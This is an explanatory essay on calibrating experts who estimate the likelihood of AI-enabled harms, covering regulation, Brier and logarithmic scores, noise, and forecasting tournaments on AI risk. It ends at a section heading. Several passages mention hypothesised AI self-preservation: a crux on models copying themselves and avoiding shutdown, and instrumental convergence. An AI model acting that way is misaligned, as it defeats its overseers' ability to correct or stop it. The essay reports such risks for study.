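# Calibrating expert assessors who estimate the likelihood of AI-enabled harms

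## What risk assessors estimate and how an estimate is judged

An AI risk assessor estimates the probability of a harm that an AI system might help to cause, such as a ransomware gang getting a chatbot to write its malware or an amateur getting a model's help with a pathogen. Companies use these estimates when deciding whether to release a model, and governments have begun to ask for them. Most of these harms have happened rarely or never, so assessors can't rely on counting past cases, and competent people who look at the same evidence can give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. Methods for calibrating assessors are meant to address these problems, and they come mostly from older fields such as weather forecasting, nuclear safety and the psychology of judgement. Calibration has to begin by establishing exactly what an assessor is estimating and how to tell whether the estimate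 was good.

### Who makes the estimates, and for what

The European Union makes the clearest demand for a likelihood estimate. Its AI Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs commits itself to estimating the probability and severity of each large-scale ("systemic") risk from its model, and to going ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and assess again. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under its safety chapter, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's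 *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A signatory may give its estimate to the AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports, as a probability distribution, as a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, or just as a word such as "moderate". A developer can therefore meet the commitment without giving a number that could be checked against later events. Yet signatories also promise a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That promise means little unless somebody records past estimates and what happened afterwards.

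Some assessors do not work for developers. Signatories give independent evaluators access to their models, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the evaluators' findings should inform the developer's estimate of probability and severity. The regulator's staff then have to decide whether to believe that estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) outlines a fuller division of labour in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. Researchers also convene expert panels, usually to estimate quantities that no test measures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that expert elicitation may be necessary where historical data are sparse,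 but that its proper use and limits for the most advanced AI "remain underexplored".

American law is vaguer about likelihood. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, covers any "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (text from Counsel Stack, a legal database). The definition quantifies the harm but not the probability. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two harm levels, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). California nonetheless requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

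The thresholds in the companies' own safety frameworks, the points at which extra safeguards become due, tend to describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Anterola and colleagues compare how three frameworks treat cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold does concern outcomes ("additional expected harm at severe scale"), and Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frameworks that share many practices but differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score can inform a risk estimate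 but not replace it, since the score leaves out who would misuse the model, against whom, and by what route. Someone still has to estimate how likely harm is, given what the model can do.

No agreed method exists for that step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop on the subject with 22 experts, point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that signatories of the EU Code must use "state of the art" methods, although nobody has defined what those are.

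### Probability as a degree of belief

The probability of an event that has never happened cannot be looked up as a past frequency. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. When everyone knows the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the throw is uncertain, which she calls aleatory uncertainty. When the die may be loaded, the 1/6 itself is in doubt, which is epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary statistics generally handle only aleatory uncertainty, while Bayesian probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something given all their evidence, covers both. AI-enabled harm looks a lot like the die that may be loaded. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty to missing knowledge: there is little history, outsiders have poor access, and developers cannot fully explain how their own models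 work.

A degree of belief can be precise. An assessor who gives an attack a probability of 1% should be indifferent between winning a prize if the attack happens and winning the same prize for drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100 balls. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Odds are convenient because an assessor can update them by multiplication. An assessor who starts at 1 to 99 and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the attack will happen as if it won't should move to 20 to 99, or about 17%.

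Thinking in factors of ten also helps when estimating rare harms. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it raises the expected loss from a $200 million attack tenfold, from $200,000 to $2 million. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have assessors choose bands about a factor of ten wide instead of single numbers, which they say would claim too much precision.

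None of this makes a belief sensible. Paté-Cornell warns that experts' opinions often carry their feelings, fears and wishes along with their knowledge.

### What a usable question fixes

"How likely is it that AI will enable a serious cyberattack?" will get answers, but nobody can score them, because two people could look back on the same year and disagree about whether the event occurred. Compare this:

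> What is the probability that, within 12 months, an attack in which criminals use a general-purpose AI model causes at least $200 million in damage?

This "$200 million question" will come up repeatedly. Even it needs some conventions, and assessors who have not heard them will supply their own.

| Element | In the $200 million question | What an assessor might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Event | At least one attack by criminals who use a model to plan it or carry it out | Attacks by states, or attacks on AI systems |
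| Severity | $200 million or more from a single attack: direct losses plus the cost of response | A year's total over many small attacks |
| Time frame | 12 months from the date of the estimate | The model's lifetime, or "soon" |
| System | Any general-purpose model that criminals can get hold of, including downloadable ones | Only one developer's newest model |
| Safeguards | Those in force on the date of the estimate, with whatever holes they have | No safeguards, or perfect ones |
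| Total or uplift | Total: the attack counts even if the criminals would have managed without AI | Only the part that AI adds |

The severity row matters because assessors with different damage figures in mind will picture different amounts of harm. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate includes losses, response costs and defensive spending. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The two figures differ by a factor of 30, largely because the first is global and the second includes only what people reported to a single American agency.

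Safeguards and access matter about as much. Anterola and colleagues scale expected harm by how people reach the model. Ordinary public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, vetted access as less than 1, and release of the model's weights (the files that let anyone run and modify it) possibly as more than 1, since users can then remove the safeguards. EU signatories must report the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out everything it can do, so one model can have two legitimate probabilities. The estimate also depends on who is attacking, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes company thresholds for often leaving open whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

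The choice between total risk and uplift probably does the most damage when nobody mentions it. Uplift is the change that access to AI causes, so in its simplest form:

uplift = P(harm with AI available) − P(harm without AI)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a $200 million criminal attack would be 2.0% without AI models and is 2.2% with them, and that criminals now use a model somewhere in every large attack. The total, which is the answer to the $200 million question, is then 2.2%, and the uplift is 0.2 percentage points. If one assessor reported the total and another reported the uplift, their figures would differ by a factor of eleven even if they agreed about everything. A drawback of the total is that it approaches the chance of any large attack as AI tools become common, whether or not AI changes that chance.

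The total is still useful because investigators can sometimes establish that criminals used a model, whereas nobody can observe the same year without AI. Uplift is closer to what a developer deciding on a release wants to know, but it is much harder to score. It also depends on what the model is compared with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticizes frameworks that compare each new model with the AI already available, because a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the last model, can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

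The time frame changes an estimate more mechanically. If an event has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it doesn't happen in ten years is 0.997^10, or 97.04%. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore 2.96%. Multiplying the annual chance by the number of years gives nearly the same answer, 3%, but this shortcut only works for small probabilities. An annual chance of 30% comes to 97% over ten years, while multiplying would give an impossible 300%.

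It is doubtful that the yearly chance of an AI-enabled harm stays constant. A steady yearly chance of 0.3% gives about 1.5% over five years, but if the chance starts at 0.3% and doubles every year, the five-year figure is about 9%. Assessors who agree about next year can therefore differ by a factor of six about the next five years, so a panel should specify the period before assessors give their estimates.

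### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

Once many questions have resolved, an assessor's forecasts can be judged on calibration, discrimination and accuracy. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an assessor is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will occur. Discrimination is how well the assessor gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. An assessor can have either without the other. For example, someone who gives every event the average frequency is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events to worry about. Accuracy is how close the forecasts are overall to what happened, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

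The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write f for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not occur and 0.81 if it does. An assessor who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

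Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, later showed how to split the score into parts. Sort the forecasts into groups that received the same probability. In group k there are n forecasts of f, and a share s of those events happened; S is the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(f − s)² − (1/N) Σ n(s − S)² + S(1 − S)

The term with (f − s)² measures calibration error. The term with (s − S)² measures discrimination, and it is subtracted because more discrimination is better. S(1 − S) reflects how unpredictable the events were as a set, which no assessor can change.

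Suppose three assessors forecast the same 20 events. Ten are in a low-frequency group, where one event happens, and ten are in a high-frequency group, where five happen. Overall, 6 of the 20 events happen, so the share that happen, S, is 0.3, and S(1 − S) = 0.21.

| Assessor | Forecast for the quiet ten | Forecast for the lively ten | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
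| A | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.254 |

A's squared errors in the quiet group are nine of 0.01 and one of 0.81, which sum to 0.90. In the lively group, they are ten of 0.25, which sum to 2.50. Dividing the total of 3.40 by the 20 forecasts gives 0.170. The decomposition gives the same result, 0 − 0.040 + 0.210 = 0.170.

C separates the two groups exactly as well as A does, but scores worse than B, who does not separate them at all, because C is overconfident. In principle, C could correct this by adjusting the numbers without learning anything new about the events, while B has no such quick fix.

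### Why the logarithmic score treats small probabilities differently

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the assessor gave to whatever happened, and lower is again better. Both scores are "proper", which means that assessors get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For example, if the true probability is p and the assessor says f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f = p.

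The Brier and logarithmic scores differ at very low probabilities. If a rare event happens, assessors who gave it probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% receive Brier scores of 0.980, 0.998 and 0.9998, which are practically the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, because each tenfold reduction in the probability adds 2.3.

Expected scores show the same pattern. If the true probability is 1%, saying 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.000081. If the true probability is 50%, saying 60% worsens it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the same two mistakes worsen the expected score by 0.014 and 0.020. An organiser who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.1% will therefore barely see it in Brier scores, and the logarithmic score seems better suited to rare, severe harms. However, logarithmic scores are volatile. An assessor who says 0% for an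 event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so the organiser has to disallow answers of 0% and 100% or accept that one surprise can outweigh a hundred good answers.

### Five assessors who agree and are wrong

Both scores can be calculated only once outcomes are known, but anyone can measure agreement as soon as the estimates come in. The measure is the spread, meaning how far apart the assessors' estimates of the same event lie. It is a mistake to treat a narrow spread as a sign of quality.

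A panel whose members agree can be less accurate than one whose members disagree. Suppose five assessors each give a probability of 1% to every one of 100 possible harms, and ten of the harms happen. Each assessor was too low by a factor of ten and has a Brier score of 0.0981 (lower is better). On a second panel, each assessor also gives every harm the same probability, but the five choose 5%, 7%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Their estimates differ by more than a factor of three, yet even the least accurate of them, at 18%, scores 0.0964, which is better than anyone on the first panel.

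Agreement between assessors is still somewhat informative. If two assessors give very different probabilities for the same well-defined event on the same evidence, at least one of them must be inaccurate. Similar probabilities are much weaker evidence of accuracy, since people who read the same report can easily share its errors. If an aid brings assessors' estimates closer together, only comparing the estimates with outcomes can show whether they also became more accurate.

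### Why rare events resist checking

For rare harms, it takes a very long time to judge estimates by outcomes. Suppose one assessor estimates a 1% chance that an event will happen in each of a series of independent trials, and another estimates 0.1%. After each trial, observers can calculate how much more probable the result was under the 1% estimate than under the 0.1% estimate.

If the event happens, the ratio is 1% / 0.1% = 10, so the evidence favours the 1% assessor by 10 to 1. If it does not, the ratio is 99% / 99.9% = 0.991, which very slightly favours the 0.1% assessor. Ratios from independent trials multiply, so their natural logarithms add. Each event adds 2.3026 to the total, and each trial without one subtracts 0.00905. Evidence of 20 to 1, which would take someone from even odds to about 95% confidence, corresponds to a total of ln 20 = 2.9957.

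Say the truth is 1%. Then the average gain per trial for the assessor who is right is

0.01 × 2.3026 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407

and 2.9957 / 0.01407 comes to about 213 trials. (The 0.01407 is the same quantity as the 0.014 above, the average cost in logarithmic score of saying 0.1% when the truth is 1%.)

Now say the truth is 0.1%. The quiet trials do the work, and the occasional event sets it back:

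0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.3026 = 0.00674

which leads to about 445 trials.

The average evidence reaches 20 to 1 at these points, but luck can move the actual evidence far from that average. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 12% chance that 213 trials produce no events, and the evidence then favours the wrong assessor by about 7 to 1. The evidence passes 20 to 1 only if there are at least three events, and the chance of that is only about 36%.

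Detecting a wrong estimate also takes more trials when the harm is rarer. If the true probability is 10% and the assessor says 1%, about 21 trials are enough on average. If the true probability is 0.1% and the assessor says 0.01%, it takes over 2,100.

The $200 million question supplies one trial a year. At that rate, it would take about two centuries to tell whether an assessor who says 1% or one who says 0.1% is closer to the truth, and by then both the models and the criminals would be very different from those the assessors had in mind. Asking about many harms at once speeds this up, but only to the extent that the harms are independent. Paté-Cornell stresses that one external event, such as an earthquake, can hit every part of a system at once, and AI can create the same problem. If criminals in fifty countries use the same model to exploit the same software flaw, fifty national versions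 of the question are much closer to one trial than to fifty.

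## Why assessors disagree about the same harm

Public estimates of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks the probability is effectively zero. It may take decades to learn who was closest, but an organiser can find out why assessors disagree before then. Some disagreements disappear when the question is worded better, but others barely change even after months of argument.

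### Seven sources of spread

If one assessor answers the $200 million question with 0.1% and another with 10%, the difference could have any of seven causes, and several may well operate at once.

| Source of spread | Example | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the question | One assessor counts any attack in which a chatbot polished the phishing emails; another counts only attacks that would have failed without AI | Have both sort the same ten invented attacks into those that count and those that don't |
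| Different evidence | One has seen a developer's confidential test results; the other has seen the public summary | Give both the same file and ask again |
| Different causal models | One thinks criminals are short of programmers, which AI fixes; the other thinks they are short of ways to launder the money, which it doesn't | Ask each for the probability *if* a model could carry out a whole intrusion alone |
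| Different starting rates | One starts from how often any cyberattack costs $200 million; the other starts from how often investigators have tied such an attack to AI | Ask for an estimate before showing any evidence about the model |
| Different use of the scale | Both think the attack very unlikely, but one writes 1% and the other 0.01% | Ask about rare events of known frequency, or ask the same question in percentages and in odds |
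| Random variation within one person | The same assessor, with the same file, says 2% in March and 5% in April | Repeat the question without warning after a few weeks |
| Incentives and selection | One works for a company that wants to release the model; the other entered the field out of worry about AI | Compare people recruited by different routes, and pay for accuracy on questions that will resolve |

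Small changes in wording can produce very different readings. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone asked "how confident should you be that a star will come up?" can reasonably answer 1/6, but might answer 4/6 if asked "could a star come up?" *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that "doom", in the debate about AI, can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly.

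People can also misread assessors' answers after collecting them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast, asked an expert panel what share of its members would say by 2030 that the world most closely resembled a "rapid" AI progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario itself and later corrected the error, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The difference matters because someone who is sure progress will be slow can still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

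Assessors who share a question and their evidence can still disagree after discussion because they started from different probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical probabilities and their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* warns that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. Different starting probabilities can make a large difference. Evidence that raises one assessor's estimate from 1% to about 17% raises another's from 0.1% to only about 2%. Both updated correctly, but they took their starting rates from different sets of past cases, and choosing the right set is hard.

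How assessors use the scale may be the strangest of the seven sources of disagreement. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, when the institute surveyed the public about the risk of extinction, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of a million. Many people probably wanted to say "possible but very unlikely" and took whatever number the format suggested. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among experts and experienced forecasters. The reader answered that even a much smaller effect could matter a great deal. Neither had data on experts. Words such as "unlikely" cause a similar problem because people attach different numbers to them.

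### Bias and noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), divide error into parts that an organiser can measure separately:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Bias is the average error of all the estimates, and noise is how widely they scatter around their own average. Level noise arises because some assessors give higher estimates than others for everything. Pattern noise arises because an assessor rates particular harms higher or lower than that person's general level would predict. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's estimates of one harm from day to day. (The book treats occasion noise as a component of pattern noise; here "pattern noise" means only the stable remainder.)

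Suppose two assessors each estimate the probability of two harms, the $200 million attack and the release of a dangerous pathogen, and estimate them again some weeks later. Suppose also that the true probability of each is 1%. All the numbers are invented.

| Assessor | Attack, first time | Attack, second time | Pathogen, first time | Pathogen, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
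| B | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Base-10 logarithms are useful here because a tenfold difference always counts as one step. On the percentage scale, A's single answer of 10% would outweigh all the other answers, and B's tenfold changes in estimate would barely show. In logarithms, 10% is −1, 1% is −2, and so on down to −5 for 0.001%. The true likelihood of each harm is 1%, or −2.

- **Bias.** The eight estimates average −3, or 0.1%, which is one step too low. Bias² is 1.
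- **Level noise.** A's estimates average −2 and B's average −4, so each lies one step from the panel's average. Level noise² is 1.
- **Pattern noise.** A averages −1.5 for the attack and −2.5 for the pathogen, half a step either side of A's usual level. B does the reverse. Pattern noise² is 0.5², or 0.25.
- **Occasion noise.** Each assessor's two answers about the same harm are one step apart, so each lies half a step from their average. Occasion noise² is 0.25.

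The mean squared error should therefore be 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Calculating it directly gives the same answer. A's errors are +1, 0, −1 and 0, and B's are −3, −2, −1 and −2. Their squares sum to 20, and 20/8 is 2.5.

If A and B talk and settle on a common level but keep their other habits, noise² falls from 1.5 to 0.5 whichever level they choose. The effect on their accuracy depends on the level. If they meet in the middle, the mean squared error falls to 1.5. If B moves to A's level, it falls to 0.5. But if A moves to B's level, the bias doubles to two steps and the mean squared error rises to 4.5, even though the pair agree much better than before.

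An organiser can measure all three kinds of noise by asking several people about several harms more than once, but cannot detect bias from the answers alone. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to a survey question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Each model's estimate was averaged over five runs. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. However, language models learn from overlapping text, so they could easily share a bias.

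Knowing the type of noise also doesn't usually identify its cause. Level noise can come from assessors' starting rates, how they use the scale, or their incentives. Pattern noise probably comes more from their evidence and causal models, which differ from harm to harm. For example, a virologist may see routes to a pathogen release that others miss but have no special insight into ransomware. Only occasion noise points to a single source, random variation within one person.

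An exercise could plausibly reduce four of the seven sources of disagreement. Clearer wording reduces differences in how assessors read the question, a shared file reduces differences in the evidence they use (unless some of it has to stay confidential), and practice on events of known frequency may correct habits in how they use the scale. Averaging two independent answers from the same person halves the squared occasion noise, from 0.25 to 0.125 in the example.

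Assessors who use different causal models or starting rates hold different beliefs, and would still disagree if each expressed those beliefs perfectly. Argument might legitimately change their minds, but an exercise that brought their estimates together without changing their reasons would only hide the disagreement. Where the disagreement comes from incentives or selection, the remedy is different rewards or a different panel, since training cannot change who was invited.

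### The 2022 tournament

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 forecasters estimated risks from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions, and 89 were experts, mostly in fields related to the risks. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them, argued with one another and revised their estimates. The institute could not check forecasts about the year 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so it offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would forecast.

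A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimates for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
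| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The tournament's AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The figures for all causes come from the institute's announcement, and those for nuclear war come from a reader's comment beneath it. The 6% and 1% estimates are for extinction from any cause, though people sometimes quote them as the estimates for AI.

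The institute describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. This also holds for extinction, where the gap is 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear war. But expressed as ratios, the two gaps are nearly the same. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like level noise, with some people expecting more disaster of every kind. That could reflect real differences of opinion about how fragile the world is, differences in how people use small numbers, or the fact that people who fear a risk are more likely to make a career of studying it.

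Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Aumann's rational agents would, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when embarrassing feedback is far off. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were about the long run. The second finding counts against those participants, but the first is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities would also make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100.

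The discussion may also have been too poor to change minds. According to comments under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the original reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls to dig into the disagreements, which the institute's next project provided.

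### Two months between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an "adversarial collaboration", a format in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

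The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read the main arguments for AI risk beforehand and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

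| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The groups' medians were still a factor of 167 apart at the end, and even this small convergence owed little to the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, which was in the news after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had survived the arrival of humans. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth sceptic's estimate rose only because the first one had contained a typing error, which is a clear case of occasion noise.

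The highest estimate among the sceptics was 30 million times the lowest at the start and 20,000 times the lowest at the end. Both ratios are far larger than the ratio between the median concerned participant's estimate and the median sceptic's. Someone who gives an estimate of one in a billion probably does not hold a belief much more precise than "almost certainly not".

Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence against the theory that people disagreed because they had not understood each other. Modest changes in belief like these may not be unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave more complicated answers.

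### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers were expected to change people's estimates for 2100. Most were due to resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and developed four into questions on which participants spent about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be after a "yes".

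One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

An invented example helps explain why even a good question narrows disagreement so little. Say a concerned assessor puts the catastrophe at 20% overall, gives the METR finding a 50% chance, and would move to 30% with the finding and 10% without it. A sceptic puts the catastrophe at 0.1%, gives the finding a 1% chance, and would move to 1% with it and 0.09% without it. The gap between them is 19.9 percentage points. It would shrink to 9.9 points without the finding but grow to 29 points with it. The sceptic therefore expects the question to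 halve the gap, to about 10 points, while the concerned assessor expects it to stay at about 19.5. The Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary of the project that people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would bring them together, because if they had one they would already disagree less.

The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted people would signal important news, although conformity could also explain it.

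### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant at 88%. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to far exceed humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In the terms used above, these are mostly differences between causal models.

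Timing accounted for a large part of the gap. When asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes occurring within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The organisers changed the outcome along with the period, so the comparison cannot show how much each change narrowed the gap, or whether the sceptics simply expected the same disaster later.

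Asking about a less extreme disaster reduced the disagreement only partly. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median sceptic gave 1%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 167 to 32, so some of the original disagreement, but not most of it, was about whether anyone would survive.

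These differences rested on different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and asked why the arrival of something more intelligent than humans should go better. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This last difference is especially hard for an exercise to remove, because a new argument that persuades one side is the sort of evidence the other side discounts.

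Assessors of nearer-term harms may find their disagreements easier to resolve. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-run AI developments, where forecasts can already be checked, and the $200 million question covers only a year. The disputes over goals and extinction hardly affect that question, although assessors could be similarly divided over what currently holds criminals back.

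### What predicts an expert's estimate

Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, to see whether knowing the arguments for AI risk predicts concern about it. Many did not know the arguments, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would find it useful to protect itself and gather resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The differences were larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable. Among people familiar with that term, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

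Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejection of them. But the correlation could equally arise because people who already worry about AI seek out the literature. Field's experiment offers some evidence on whether reading changes people's views. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI misuse, and rated the same statements before and after. Concern rose slightly, but the change could not be distinguished from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and reading a short passage is a weak test of what years of reading might do.

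Views differed more clearly by occupation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most came through a single fellowship programme. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. The survey also measured agreement with statements, so it cannot show how familiarity or occupation would change a stated probability.

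*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much selection might affect estimates. Before a Harvard event about AI risk began, audience members estimated the likelihood of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, and their median answer fell in the 40–60% band. A very similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, but these respondents were also members of the public, and they answered more than two years later. They chose from bands instead of writing a number, and their question included the word "unimpeded" to describe AI development, which the researchers' question did not. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers would have to ask attendees and similar people who did not attend the same question, in the same format and at the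 same time.

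## Likelihood scales and their reference examples

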